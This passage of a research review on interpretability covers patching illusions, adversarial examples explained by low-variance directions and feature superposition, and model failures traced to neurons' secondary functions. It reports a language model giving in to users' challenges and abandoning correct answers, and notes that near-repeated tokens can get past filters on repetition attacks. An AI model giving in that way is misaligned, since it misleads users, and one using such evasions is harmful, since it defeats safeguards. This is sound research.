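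The experiment on facts has a different weakness, which is that Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts, so training may have found a direction that only produces one particular answer. Wu and colleagues recommend training on many examples and testing on others. They would see well-supported cases as interesting "evidence of latent causal structure rather than a worrisome illusion".

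Much of this dispute is about what an explanation should describe. A pathway that carried no signal while the network produced a particular answer does not belong in an explanation of that answer, but it does belong in an explanation of everything the network's components could do.

### When a part has more effect than the whole

In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) propose comparing the effect of a learned direction with the effect of patching the whole state at the same place. Patching the whole state requires no training and transfers everything the network computed there. In published results, a learned direction often has a larger effect than patching the whole state that contains it.

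They explain how this can happen with a state of two numbers. Suppose a new input changes the first number by 1 and leaves the second alone, and the output is the sum of the two. The researcher can copy the whole change or split it into two perpendicular parts:

| Part copied | Change in the state | Change in the output |
|---|---|---|
| Whole state | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Direction at 22.5 degrees to the first number | (0.854, 0.354) | 1.21 |
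| Direction perpendicular to that one | (0.146, −0.354) | −0.21 |

The first part has a larger effect than the whole because it raises the second number, which the input didn't change. The other part lowers it again. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only when the rest has an opposing effect.

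They also derive how large the excess can be. If the output depends on one direction, at an angle θ to the average change in the state, then

largest effect of one direction ÷ effect of the whole state = ½ × (1 + 1 ÷ cos θ)

At 45 degrees, as in the example, the ratio is 1.21. In the tested models, the median angle just before the output was about 80 degrees on tasks with two possible answers, for a ratio of about 3.3. The pure case of a dormant pathway is 90 degrees, where the whole state has no effect but a patch along a suitable direction still does.

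The experiments covered 90 tasks and 14 language models. With its usual training objective, which rewards a larger effect, DAS learned directions that had a larger effect than the whole state just before the output in 1,103 of 1,168 cases. Their median effect was between 1.6 and 3 times as large, depending on the model. Tanyel and Ayvaz then changed only the objective, training DAS to match the whole state's effect. The learned directions' effect was then a median of 3 percent from that target, so most of the excess had come from the training objective.

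The same thing happened at earlier layers. In one example, researchers prompted Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, to judge a movie review containing the word "cherished". Replacing the whole state at that word in a middle layer had 9 percent of the effect of replacing the entire review, while replacing only the part along the DAS direction had 86 percent. When the researchers held attention fixed, the second figure also fell to 9 percent. The DAS direction had worked mainly by increasing attention to the word in later parts of the model.

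Across six small models, DAS had a larger effect than copying the whole state at 16,489 of the 18,221 places tested. At 4,300 places, DAS changed the output even though copying the whole state had no significant positive effect. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 4 percent of the effect of replacing the whole input, but one in ten was above 43 percent.

Comparing a direction's effect with that of the whole state doesn't settle whether the network uses that direction. In the three-neuron network, the misleading direction has exactly the same effect as the whole state. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction elsewhere in GPT-2 that they consider faithful to the model's computation, even though it has a larger effect than the whole state there.

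A whole-state patch also measures only a net effect. Makelov and colleagues point out that a dormant pathway can be described as two pathways that normally cancel. Suppose one adds 2 to a score and the other subtracts 2. Copying both changes nothing, so a test on ordinary inputs could not reveal that an input affecting only one of them would shift the score by 2.

Mistaking one route for another could also undermine safety work. Tanyel and Ayvaz suggest that an edit trained to remove a harmful behavior might suppress it through a route the network doesn't normally use for that behavior, leaving the original route in place. They have not tested this, and their experiments covered patches rather than permanent edits.

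They also leave open whether inputs can activate the pathways that their patches activated. In the three-neuron network, no input can, even one chosen by an attacker, because the second neuron is always zero. Larger networks may be different, since many more signals feed into each internal state. Backup attention heads show that normally inactive components can take over after an ablation, but an ablation, like a patch, changes the network's internals rather than its input. A successful patch shows that a pathway can have an effect, but doesn't show that it has that effect on natural inputs. To show that a dormant pathway causes a rare failure, researchers would have to find an input that activates it.

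## Do adversarial inputs act through weak directions and overlapping features?

An adversarial example for an image classifier is an image that someone has changed slightly so that the classifier gives a different answer, although a person would still give the original one. If x is the list of pixel values in the original image, the attacker looks for a change δ such that

answer(x + δ) ≠ answer(x), with size(δ) ≤ ε

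where ε is small enough that people barely notice the change. In some experiments, for example, each pixel can change by at most 2 on a scale from 0 to 255. A standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly moves the pixels in the direction that raises the classifier's loss fastest, and pulls the image back whenever the total change exceeds ε.

Two hypotheses might explain why such small changes work, and both involve things that explanations tend to leave out. The changes may act along directions in which ordinary images hardly vary, or they may combine the effects of many small overlaps between features in superposition. Both hypotheses could be true of the same network.

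### Directions in which images hardly vary

Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues (2017), in *Enhancing Robustness of Machine Learning Systems via Data Transformations*, explain why a classifier might depend on low-variance directions. They consider a linear classifier, which multiplies each part of the input by a coefficient and adds up the results. They describe each image by its principal components, perpendicular directions ordered by how much the training images vary along them. For two components to influence the score equally, the one with the smaller standard deviation needs a proportionally larger coefficient.

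Suppose images typically vary by 10 along component A and by 0.1 along component B, and the two components are equally useful for telling two classes apart. A classifier might give A a coefficient of 0.1 and B a coefficient of 10, so that each typically moves the score by 1. An attacker who shifts an image by 0.2 along A changes the score by 0.02, but the same shift along B changes it by 2.

Bhagoji and colleagues checked this on a linear classifier trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Many low-variance components did have large coefficients, but the component with the most variance had the largest because it separates the classes best. The best attack on a linear classifier changes each component in proportion to its coefficient, so an attack on this classifier would use the highest-variance component as well as many low-variance ones.

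They then trained classifiers without the low-variance components. To fool these classifiers, attackers had to change the images up to five times as much, and accuracy on ordinary images usually fell by only 0.5 to 2 percentage points. This is good evidence that the weak directions had made attacks easier, but attacks were still possible without them.

A more extreme case is a direction in which the training images do not vary at all. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) studies changes along such directions. These changes should never affect the answer, because no two training images differ in that direction, but for the same reason the network cannot learn from the training data to ignore them.

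### Where the perturbations fall

Mouton (2024), in *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks*, measured which components attacks on real networks use. The study took 12 networks trained on small photographs and, for each of 10,000 images, searched for the smallest change that would alter the network's answer. It then divided the changes among three groups of principal components:

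| Components | Share of the images' variance | Share of the adversarial change |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 70% | About 1% or less |
| Middle | 29% | Most of the remainder |
| Lowest | 1% | 40–80% |

This supports the hypothesis less strongly than it seems to, because the groups contain very different numbers of components. Images in CIFAR-10, one of the collections Mouton used, have 3,072 pixel values and therefore 3,072 components. The 2023 theory paper reports that the first 98 hold 90 percent of the variance, so the top group must contain fewer than 98. Even a change in a random direction would put less than about 3 percent of its size in that group, and most of it would fall on the many components with little variance.

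The middle group is more informative because its components contributed the most individually. This fits a modified version of the argument by Bhagoji and colleagues, in which a component is a good target if it varies little but still helps to distinguish the classes. The lowest components may contain too little information for the network to give them much weight.

Mouton also searched for changes using only the three to eight strongest components. These changes were easy to see. Some blacked out parts of a photograph, and one added a faint shoe to a picture of trousers, which the network then classified as an ankle boot. The changes may have been so visible partly because the search was limited to so few directions.

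Adversarial examples do not have to rely on low-variance directions. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) found that the apparent importance of these directions on MNIST did not extend to the CIFAR photographs. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) also cites work by Stutz and colleagues, who found adversarial examples that stay within the normal range of variation in the data.

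### Perturbations inside the network

A small change to an image's pixels can cause a large change in a network's later layers. Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2024), in *The Anatomy of Adversarial Attacks*, compared the activations for original and attacked images in five ImageNet classifiers. The activations became less similar with depth, and under the stronger attacks their cosine similarity fell to about 0.2 near the end of two of the networks.

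The researchers then subtracted the original activations from the attacked ones in a late layer and found the principal components of the difference. Depending on the network and the attack, between 0.3 and 11.5 percent of the components accounted for half of its variance. The researchers also extracted a few main directions with a related method, and moving the original activations along one of them was often enough to change the network's answer. These directions depended mostly on the class the attacker was aiming for, and were similar across attacks and starting classes.

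A perturbation that looks like scattered noise in the pixels can produce a fairly organized shift in the network's internal activations. Mikriukov and colleagues measured the components of the perturbation, not those of ordinary activations, so their result does not necessarily conflict with the low-variance hypothesis. A perturbation could be concentrated in a few directions that are almost unused on ordinary images. A researcher who kept only the strongest directions of ordinary activity would then discard the ones that the attack uses.

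### How small overlaps add up

Superposition offers a different explanation. Suppose a layer's state h is a sum of features, where feature i has activation aᵢ and direction vᵢ, and every direction has length 1:

h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃ + …

To read feature j, the network measures h along vⱼ, which means taking the dot product of the two. Since vⱼ · vⱼ = 1, the result is

vⱼ · h = aⱼ + sum over all other features i of aᵢ(vⱼ · vᵢ)

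The first term is the feature's own activation. Each remaining term is interference from another feature, equal to that feature's activation multiplied by its overlap with feature j. On ordinary inputs most features are inactive, so few of these terms are nonzero and a threshold can remove the interference. An attacker can look for an input that activates many overlapping features at once.

Consider an invented layer with two dimensions, in which the direction for "dog" is (1, 0). The network reports a dog if the reading along that direction is above 0.5. The layer also represents four textures:

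| Feature | Direction | Overlap with "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| Brick | (0.2, 0.98) | 0.2 |
| Leaves | (0.2, −0.98) | 0.2 |
| Sand | (0.15, 0.989) | 0.15 |
| Gravel | (0.15, −0.989) | 0.15 |

An image of a brick wall activates "brick" at strength 1 and gives a dog reading of 0.2. Brick and leaves together give 0.4, still below the threshold. If an attacker activates all four textures at strength 1, the reading is 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.7, and the network classifies the image as a dog.

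The second coordinates cancel, so the layer's state is (0.7, 0). An image with a dog at strength 0.7 and no textures would produce the same state, so no later layer could distinguish the two images.

Real layers have far more features, so each change can be much smaller. If 1,000 features each overlap with "dog" by 0.03, raising each one's activation by 0.02 adds 0.6 to the reading. A person might notice if the attacker added that much of a real dog to the image, but would be less likely to notice 1,000 faint changes to unrelated features.

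### A task with known features

Elhage and colleagues suggested this mechanism in 2022. In their tiny networks, vulnerability to adversarial attack more than tripled as superposition formed, but they hesitated to say how much superposition explains adversarial examples in practice.

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) tested whether adversarial inputs act through overlapping features, using a task where they knew every feature. Each input is a list of numbers, divided into one block per class, and the correct answer is the class whose block has the largest sum. Before answering, the network has to compress the list into fewer dimensions than there are classes, which forces the class directions to overlap. Because the correct answer depends only on the sums, the researchers could recalculate it after each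 attack. They counted an attack as successful only if the network's answer changed and the correct answer did not.

They first worked out the best attack mathematically. To raise the target class's score as far as possible above the original class's score, an attacker should change each input number i by an amount proportional to

vᵢ · (w_target − w_original)

where vᵢ is the direction along which that number enters the compressed layer, and each w is the direction along which the network reads a class. In this task, the network writes and reads each class along roughly the same direction.

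This formula can give a large role to a class that is neither the original nor the target. Suppose the original class has the direction (1, 0) and the target has (0, 1), so the difference, target minus original, is (−1, 1). If a third class has the direction (0.71, −0.71), the best attack changes the inputs of the original, target and third classes in the proportions −1, 1 and −1.4, so the third class's inputs change the most. If the third class's direction is (0.71, 0.71) instead, the attack does not change its inputs.

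Stevinson and colleagues then ran PGD and compared the perturbations it found with the predicted ones. The average cosine similarity was 0.97 with six classes in two dimensions, 0.96 with 30 classes in ten dimensions, and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30 dimensions. Random directions had a similarity of about zero.

The match is not very surprising, because the network in this experiment is linear and the formula gives the best attack on any linear network of this kind, with or without superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* likewise notes that the formula alone doesn't show that superposition causes the vulnerability.

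Stevinson and colleagues provide better evidence from experiments that changed the amount of superposition. When the compressed layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, the network learned perpendicular directions, and all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. When they kept the layer at two dimensions and increased the number of classes from two to eight, accuracy under attack fell from 98.7 to 11.1 percent. Some of that fall may occur because adding classes brings the leading classes' sums closer together. In another test, they forced one class's direction to stay perpendicular to all the others. Attacks between the remaining classes then left that class's inputs unchanged.

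### Why an attack on one network can fool another

Adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that an image designed to fool one network also fools another trained separately. Overlapping features could explain this if both networks learn the same overlaps, even if the directions themselves differ. If one network's feature directions are a rotated copy of the other's, the dot products between features are the same in both networks, and so is the best attack.

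To test this, Stevinson and colleagues trained networks from different random starting points on three versions of the data:

| Relationship between classes in the data | Attacks that transferred |
|---|---|
| Independent | 5% |
| Active in pairs | 33% |
| Arranged in a ring, with neighbors often active together | 98% |

Independent classes can go in almost any order, so each network arranged them differently. The ring allowed only one good arrangement, apart from rotations, and the networks nearly always learned it, so an attack that combined overlaps in one network also worked in the others. In a network with a different arrangement, the same changes could cancel out.

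### Image classifiers

The researchers also tested vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and use attention to combine them. They added a narrow layer just before the final classification and varied its width. For each successful attack, they used the overlaps between class directions to predict how the scores of all other classes would change. They compared these predictions with an estimate of how far the perturbation pushed the image toward each class.

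On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. On three other image datasets, the correlation also fell as the layer widened. In one example, an attack that made the network mistake a truck for a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", as expected from the overlaps.

The same pattern appeared without an added layer. When Stevinson and colleagues increased weight decay, a training penalty that keeps weights small, the network used fewer of its 384 dimensions. As the number needed to explain 95 percent of the variance fell from 29 to 6, the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

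These correlations show how an attack affects the other classes, but they are weaker evidence about why it succeeds. A network with a two-dimensional layer calculates all ten scores from the same two numbers, so a change that favors "car" over "truck" will almost inevitably move the other scores in roughly the predicted pattern, whatever made the network vulnerable.

Accuracy under attack was 11.5 percent with the narrowest final layer and 13.8 percent with the widest, although accuracy on ordinary images rose from 58 to 89 percent. Stevinson and colleagues cite this to show that the vulnerability doesn't simply come from reduced capacity. It also suggests that overlap in the final layer isn't the main cause, because if it were, widening that layer should have made the network much more robust. The attacks may have used superposition in earlier layers, which the experiment did not control,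 or something unrelated to superposition.

### Robust and non-robust networks

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, asked whether making a network robust reduces its superposition. They used adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked inputs as well as ordinary ones.

The first experiments used small networks that represent 100 features in 20 dimensions. Adversarial training made these networks store fewer features per dimension, and in one comparison, the average interference in the non-robust network was about twice that in the robust one. But the amount of superposition didn't fully explain how vulnerable a network was. Vulnerability dipped when features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions, and robust networks often resisted attacks better than their level of superposition would suggest. The arrangement of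 the overlaps therefore seems to matter too.

Gorton and Lewis suggest thinking of ordinary training as minimizing average interference, and adversarial training as minimizing the worst interference an attacker can cause. That could explain why adversarial training reduced superposition in their networks.

For a more realistic test, Gorton and Lewis used versions of the image classifier ResNet-18 that other researchers had trained against attacks of different strengths. Nobody can directly count the features in such a network, so they trained SAEs on its activations and treated reconstruction error as a sign of superposition. With the same number of active SAE features, the more robust networks had lower error. PGD also increased the average number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351, as expected if attacks work by activating many features at once, but a simpler, one-step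 attack raised it only to 128.

Both measures could reflect something other than superposition. Gorton and Lewis say they can't think of anything except superposition that would lower the SAE error, but Zaher and colleagues found in experiments with artificial data that curvature also affects it. Adversarial training might therefore lower the error by making a network's representations less curved or less detailed. An SAE trained on ordinary images may also need extra features to approximate unfamiliar activations, even if the network doesn't use them. Gorton and Lewis had no way to change superposition directly in ResNet-18, so they could not test whether reducing it would make the network more robust.

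### Sufficient but not necessary

The controlled experiments are convincing evidence that superposition can make a network vulnerable. As Stevinson and colleagues acknowledge, the experiments don't show that superposition is necessary for vulnerability. An attack uses whichever weakness needs the smallest change to the input, and in many networks that may be something other than superposition.

Image size is one possible reason that small changes can fool a classifier. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) compares classifiers trained on the same kinds of images at different resolutions. In one collection, the average squared change needed to fool the classifier fell about 15-fold as the resolution rose from 64 to 400. The paper leaves open whether the cause is high-dimensional geometry, the structure of real images, or the networks themselves.

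Alternatively, perturbations may contain real information that people can't see. Mouton describes an experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, who trained a network only on adversarial images, labeled with the wrong answers that the attacks had produced. The network still classified ordinary images well, so the perturbations must have contained patterns that help identify the classes. Gorton and Lewis argue that superposition could explain this too, if the perturbations combine many useful features that interfere with one another. The experiment doesn't distinguish between the two accounts.

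Even if superposition causes only some adversarial examples, explanations that describe features one at a time can miss them. In the invented layer, a researcher who looked for features with an overlap of at least 0.25 with "dog" would find none, and ablating any one texture on ordinary images would never change the answer. Yet an attacker can combine the four overlaps to produce a false "dog" answer. Interference weights, which individually have little effect on ordinary text, could also cause errors in combination. Researchers can look for the particular response behind an error built from a neuron's second meaning, but this failure depends only on how the features' directions overlap and can occur even when every feature is labeled accurately.

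## Which observed failures have been traced to a secondary function?

Researchers have traced very few failures convincingly to a secondary function. The clearest example is a language model that goes off track when asked to repeat one word many times. A convincing case should meet three conditions:

- Secondary function: the component performs the function behind the failure more weakly, or on fewer inputs, than the function in its usual explanation.
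- Causal test: removing or changing that function altered the error.
- Surprise: someone who knew only the dominant function would not have predicted the error.

Some suggestive evidence doesn't meet these conditions. The indirect-object circuit does badly on prompts about kisses and necklaces, but nobody has identified the components responsible. An attack that adds up small overlaps between many features doesn't meet them either, because it doesn't require any single unit to have a second function.

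### Pasting an igloo into a corridor

In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) introduced the logical formulas that La Rosa and colleagues later extended to weaker activations. They studied the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained to recognize scenes. They built each formula one concept at a time, keeping the ten best candidates at each step. When they allowed only one concept, they labeled one neuron "bullring", but longer formulas showed that it responds to most kinds of sports field.

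Each neuron in the layer has a weight for every scene class. Mu and Andreas looked for neurons that strongly supported a class but whose formulas included something unrelated to it. One neuron that supports "clean room" also responds to ice and igloos. When they pasted an igloo into a photograph of a corridor, the network's answer changed to "clean room". Three other classifiers didn't consistently make the same mistake, so it probably came from how this network combined concepts, not from a bias in the training photographs.

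The igloo meets the surprise condition, and the formula pointed to the error before anyone had seen it. But the causal test is incomplete because the researchers changed only the image, not the neuron. Suppose the network scores the original photograph 12 for "corridor" and 10 for "clean room". If the igloo raises the neuron's activation by 5 and the neuron's weight toward "clean room" is 0.6, "clean room" gains 3 points and wins 13 to 12. Returning the neuron to its earlier activation should then restore "corridor". Without this test, the researchers can't rule out other neurons that respond to smooth white surfaces. Mu and Andreas warn against treating their explanations as causal proof.

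Because the formulas use only the strongest activations, the igloo is also a second concept rather than a weak response. The published examples are a handful of successes, with no overall success rate. Pasted objects that were too small did not change the answer, and another example, which changed the answer for a street to "fire escape", was less reliable than the igloo.

In a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, one neuron responds to "nobody" in the second sentence and supports the answer "contradiction". Changing "The ladies are cooking" to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking" made the model wrongly answer "contradiction". The neuron's strongest function is itself a bad rule, so an explanation that kept only that function would have been enough to predict the error.

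### Ships, cars and success rates in CLIP

Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, measured how often deliberate attempts to produce errors of this kind succeed. They found that ablation understates what CLIP's neurons do, because other neurons compensate. They therefore calculated what each neuron contributes to the output through the attention heads in later layers.

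Each CLIP neuron's contribution is significant on fewer than 2 percent of images, and replacing it with its average on the other images hardly changed CLIP's accuracy. The contribution lies roughly along one direction in the space CLIP uses for both images and text, so the researchers could describe that direction as a weighted sum of words. Many of these sums mix unrelated concepts, such as ships and cars. The clearest of their examples is a neuron that combines stretch limousines, yachts and pinstriped suits.

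To create images that CLIP would misclassify, they followed four steps:

1. Choose a correct class and a wrong one, such as "dog" and "deer", and find the 100 neurons that most affect the choice between them.
2. Score every word by its weight in each neuron's sum, multiplied by how strongly that neuron favors the wrong class. A weight of 0.3 in a neuron that favors "deer" by 0.5 adds 0.15 to the word's score.
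3. Ask a language model to describe scenes that contain the correct class and some of the 25 top words, but nothing related to the wrong class.
4. Generate 100 images from the descriptions, and remove any that show the wrong class or lack the correct one.

The table shows how many images out of 100 fooled CLIP, averaged over three runs. For comparison, the researchers also chose words in three other ways: using random neurons, using the effects of ablating neurons, and working directly from the meanings of the two class names.

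| Correct class → CLIP's answer | Random neurons | Ablation effects | Class names | Effects through attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse → automobile | 1.0 | 2.8 | 1.0 | 5.3 |
| Dog → deer | 0.3 | 6.3 | 3.3 | 22.7 |
| Bird → frog | 0.3 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 8.0 |
| Ship → truck | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| Ship → automobile | 1.3 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 7.0 |

The comparison with class names is relevant to the surprise condition because, if the neurons only encoded obvious associations, words chosen from the class names should have worked as well. They worked much worse for dogs and ships. The difference for birds is uncertain, because results varied by several images from run to run.

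At least 77 percent of the images failed to fool CLIP, even though it had only two answers to choose from. Gandelsman and colleagues suggest that interactions between neurons may explain some of these failures, since one neuron's activity could prevent another from activating. They didn't ablate the chosen neurons on the images that did fool CLIP to see whether the right answer returned. The comparison with random neurons therefore shows that the chosen neurons were useful for finding errors, but not that they caused those errors.

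### Why does Llama say that 9.11 is larger than 9.8?

The best-known case involves Llama-3.1-8B, which often answers that 9.8 is smaller than 9.11. Meng, Huang and colleagues at the research lab Transluce investigated the error in *Monitor* (2024), a demonstration of a tool that labels a model's neurons and groups the ones active on a prompt. They found that neurons associated with Bible verses and the September 11 attacks contributed to it. Removing the Bible-verse neurons raised the model's accuracy on number comparisons by 21 percentage points.

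The explanation is appealing because verse 9:11 does come after verse 9:8. It meets the causal condition, at least for the neurons as a group. It also plausibly involves a secondary function, since neurons labeled for Bible verses were active on a question about decimals. But it only partly meets the surprise condition. The dominant function explains the error quite well once someone knows that the neurons are active, though the label doesn't indicate that they activate on decimals at all.

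A rise in accuracy also doesn't show that the neurons process the decimals as Bible verses. They might push the model toward one answer for some other reason. One way to check would be to ask the model whether 9.8 or 9.311 is larger. No chapter of the Bible has 311 verses, so if the verse explanation is right, removing the neurons should help less with this pair.

Later work offers several competing explanations for why models judge 9.11 to be larger than 9.9. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, attributes the error to the way models divide text into tokens. If 9.11 becomes "9", "." and "11", and 9.9 becomes "9", "." and "9", a model that compares the last tokens will pick 9.11 as larger, even if none of its neurons has an unrelated function.

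Sandoval (2025), in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, found that the instruction-tuned version of the same model always made the error in a question-and-answer format and never made it in a simpler one. Both formats contain the same two numbers, so neither tokens nor Bible verses alone can explain the error. A full explanation must also include how the format changes the neurons' activity or how later layers use that activity.

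Sandoval corrected the answer by copying the output of layer 10's attention heads from a successful run into a failing one, and caused the error by copying in the other direction. Sandoval also chose eight neurons that were unusually active when the model failed and tried shifting them toward their activations in successful runs. This never corrected the answer, and only one of the eight differed meaningfully between successful and failing runs. The experiment casts doubt on simple repairs that use a few neurons, but it doesn't directly test Transluce's result, because Sandoval didn't choose the neurons by their labels.

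Sandoval's paper reports 1,000 successful repairs in 1,000 trials, but the model ran at temperature zero, where it normally gives the same answer to the same prompt every time, so the trials are close to one trial repeated. Only two of five number pairs produced the error in the question-and-answer format, and the repair failed on one of them, 10.9 and 10.11. The appendix also gives a question-and-answer prompt as its example of the simple format, so it is unclear which wording succeeded.

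A small study of Google's Gemma-2-2B, *Debugging Numeric Comparisons in LLMs*, suggests a more general bias. It tested the model on questions of the form "Is a > b?" On decimal comparisons, the model was always correct when the right answer was "yes", but only 5 to 15 percent of the time when it was "no". Signals in earlier layers distinguished the two cases much better than the final answer did. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) found a similar gap when models compared numbers written in different notations.

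The Gemma study ranked the 9,216 neurons in the last layer by how strongly each pushed the model toward the wrong answer. Ablating the worst 50 improved accuracy considerably, including on questions not used in the ranking. The study didn't label the neurons, so nobody knows what else they do, but it shows that removing a small group of neurons can correct the model's comparisons even when nobody has interpreted those neurons. Gemma may fail for different reasons from Llama, but the result makes Llama's 21-point improvement weaker evidence for the Bible-verse explanation in particular.

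### Repeating a word hundreds of times

*Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) studies a failure in which some language models, when asked to repeat a single word many times, eventually produce unrelated text. Users can trigger this failure without access to a model's internals.

Massive activations at the first token of a text draw attention to that token. In Llama 2, the first attention layer marks the token, and a few neurons in a later layer respond to the mark by producing the massive activations. Yona and colleagues call these sink neurons, because the first token absorbs attention that has no more useful target.

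Repeating one word many times can produce the same mark. Attention computes a weighted average over earlier tokens. If a prompt has 10 ordinary tokens followed by 490 copies of "poem", and attention weights all 500 tokens equally, the copies contribute 98 percent of the average. As the number of copies grows, the layer's output approaches its output for a single "poem" at the start of a text. The sink neurons then activate on the repeated words, so those words attract far too much attention.

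This case meets all three conditions:

- Secondary function: on ordinary text the neurons mark the start, and long repetitions are rare.
- Causal test: setting the sink neurons to zero greatly reduced the abnormal values on repeated words. Zeroing them also removes the useful signal on the first token, so the researchers designed a more targeted correction. It stopped the failure without harming the model's performance on other tasks.
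- Surprise: the description "marks the first token" gives no reason to expect activity hundreds of tokens later.

The mechanism also led Yona and colleagues to predict and find that sequences of different but similar tokens could trigger the same neurons. A filter that blocks only exact repetition would miss an attack that uses such sequences.

With enough repetitions, the secondary response grows until the values on the repeated words are about as large as those on the first token. If a researcher's dataset contained such sequences, they would appear among the top-activating examples. The usual explanation leaves them out because they are rare in ordinary text.

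### Race in medical and mortgage decisions

Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, searched two Gemma 2 models for the SAE features that best predicted whether a hospital patient was Black or white. In both models, the best predictor was described as relating to African-American ethnicity, but in medical notes it also activated on mentions of cocaine use, incarceration and gunshot wounds.

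They then asked the models to invent patients with particular conditions. Of the patients the smaller model invented with cocaine abuse, 88 percent were Black. Setting the feature to zero reduced this to 46 percent, while an instruction to avoid stereotypes reduced it only to 64 percent. The share also fell from 85 to 52 percent for high blood pressure in pregnancy and, in the larger model, from 99 to 73 percent for uterine fibroids.

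This comes close to meeting all three conditions. The feature's general description wouldn't lead anyone to expect it to respond to cocaine, and removing the feature reduced the bias. But zeroing it everywhere also removes its dominant function, which could reduce the number of Black patients regardless of what activated the feature. A more precise test would zero it only on words such as "cocaine". The researchers also passed the SAE's reconstruction to the later layers, so some of the change may come from reconstruction error. Comparing the results with those from a reconstruction that kept the feature would separate the two effects.

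The result didn't extend well to more realistic tasks. When the models assessed patients from medical notes or scenarios, changing the stated race shifted their answers. Removing seven to nine race-related features slightly reduced this bias in two of five tests and had no effect in the other three. Ahsan and Wallace suggest that information about race may be more spread out in these tasks and mixed with medical concepts. So a unit that explains a failure in a simple test may not explain similar failures elsewhere.

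Their study also includes a harmless example of a misleading label, a feature described as "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs" that activated on heart-valve replacements in hospital notes. As with BERT's neurons, the choice of text determined which function researchers saw.

Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, studied mortgage decisions by Google's Gemma-3-12B. They wrote 1,500 pairs of applications that differed only in whether the applicant's name was associated with Black or white Americans. The model's decisions showed no racial bias. But in some tests, adding the average internal difference between the two groups back into a sensitive layer reversed nearly all of the decisions. The researchers couldn't trace this difference to particular sparse autoencoder (SAE) features.

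That is evidence that an SAE-based explanation could miss information that can change a decision. It isn't a traced failure, because the original decisions were fair and the researchers multiplied the difference by 5 to 40 before adding it. They also found that another language model could rewrite the prompts to produce bias against applicants with Black-associated names. This is closer to a real failure, but it would meet the causal condition only if removing the same internal difference also removed the bias from the rewritten prompts.

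### Errors that come from the main function

Some failures have a well-tested cause that isn't a secondary function. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (Agarwal, Tariq J. and Rajbhar, 2026) examines solutions to math problems in which a language model wrote one wrong plus or minus sign and then did the remaining arithmetic correctly. In five models, the same late layers wrote both the correct signs and the wrong ones.

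In Llama-3.3-70B, subtracting one direction from the internal state reversed 13 of 14 wrong minus signs in calculus problems. It also broke answers in which a minus was correct, but left all 72 correct plus signs unchanged. Subtracting random directions of the same size had no such effect. The direction therefore seems to represent a minus sign, whether or not it is correct. The same edit almost never worked in Microsoft's Phi-4, which writes the sign redundantly across about 15 layers, so a failed edit doesn't show that researchers chose the wrong place to edit.

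Sometimes it isn't clear which function is dominant. *Perturbation Probing* (2026) found 20 neurons in Qwen3.5-2B, a small language model, that made it abandon correct answers when a user challenged them. The model did this on 11 of 30 questions, and on none with the neurons ablated. But ablating just 10 of them stopped the model from correcting users' false assumptions, which it had done on 103 of 200 prompts. Someone who knew only that the neurons help the model correct users might not expect them to make it give in as well. But both behaviors could come from one function, reconsidering what someone has just said.

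### How few cases qualify

| Failure | Secondary function | Causal test | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Igloo makes a corridor a "clean room" | Yes | Image only | Yes |
| Generated images fool CLIP | Probably | Image only | Mostly |
| 9.8 judged smaller than 9.11 | Probably | Yes, but the cause is disputed | Partly |
| Repeated words derail a model | Yes, but not weak | Yes | Yes |
| Invented patients follow racial stereotypes | Yes | Yes, but imprecise | Yes |
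| Mortgage decisions reverse | Unclear | Induced failure only | Yes |
| Wrong signs in mathematics | No | Yes | No |
| Model gives in to users | Unclear | Yes | Unclear |

Only the repeated-word failure clearly meets every condition, though the invented patients come close. Neither case depends on a weak response, and the igloo formulas don't either, since they come from the top 0.5 percent of activations. These cases are therefore better evidence against using too narrow a dataset than against ignoring low activations.

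Researchers usually notice a failure first and then look for a cause, which makes the evidence harder to judge because there are many possible explanations in a large model. Llama-3.1-8B has about 459,000 neurons outside its attention heads. If only one in a thousand had a label that suggested a reason to put 9.11 after 9.8, researchers would still have about 459 candidates. Besides Bible verses and dates, their labels might include software versions and numbered document sections.

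A reader's comment on *Introducing Transluce*, the lab's announcement on the forum LessWrong, describes a search for the neurons behind a wrong answer. Llama had answered that "berry" contains no Rs. The reader found active neurons related to currency and Indian cities, guessed that the model was reading "Rs" as an abbreviation for rupees, and suppressed those neurons. The model then answered correctly. The rupee reading could be the real cause of the error, but the evidence comes from one question, and the comment doesn't compare the result with suppressing other neurons.

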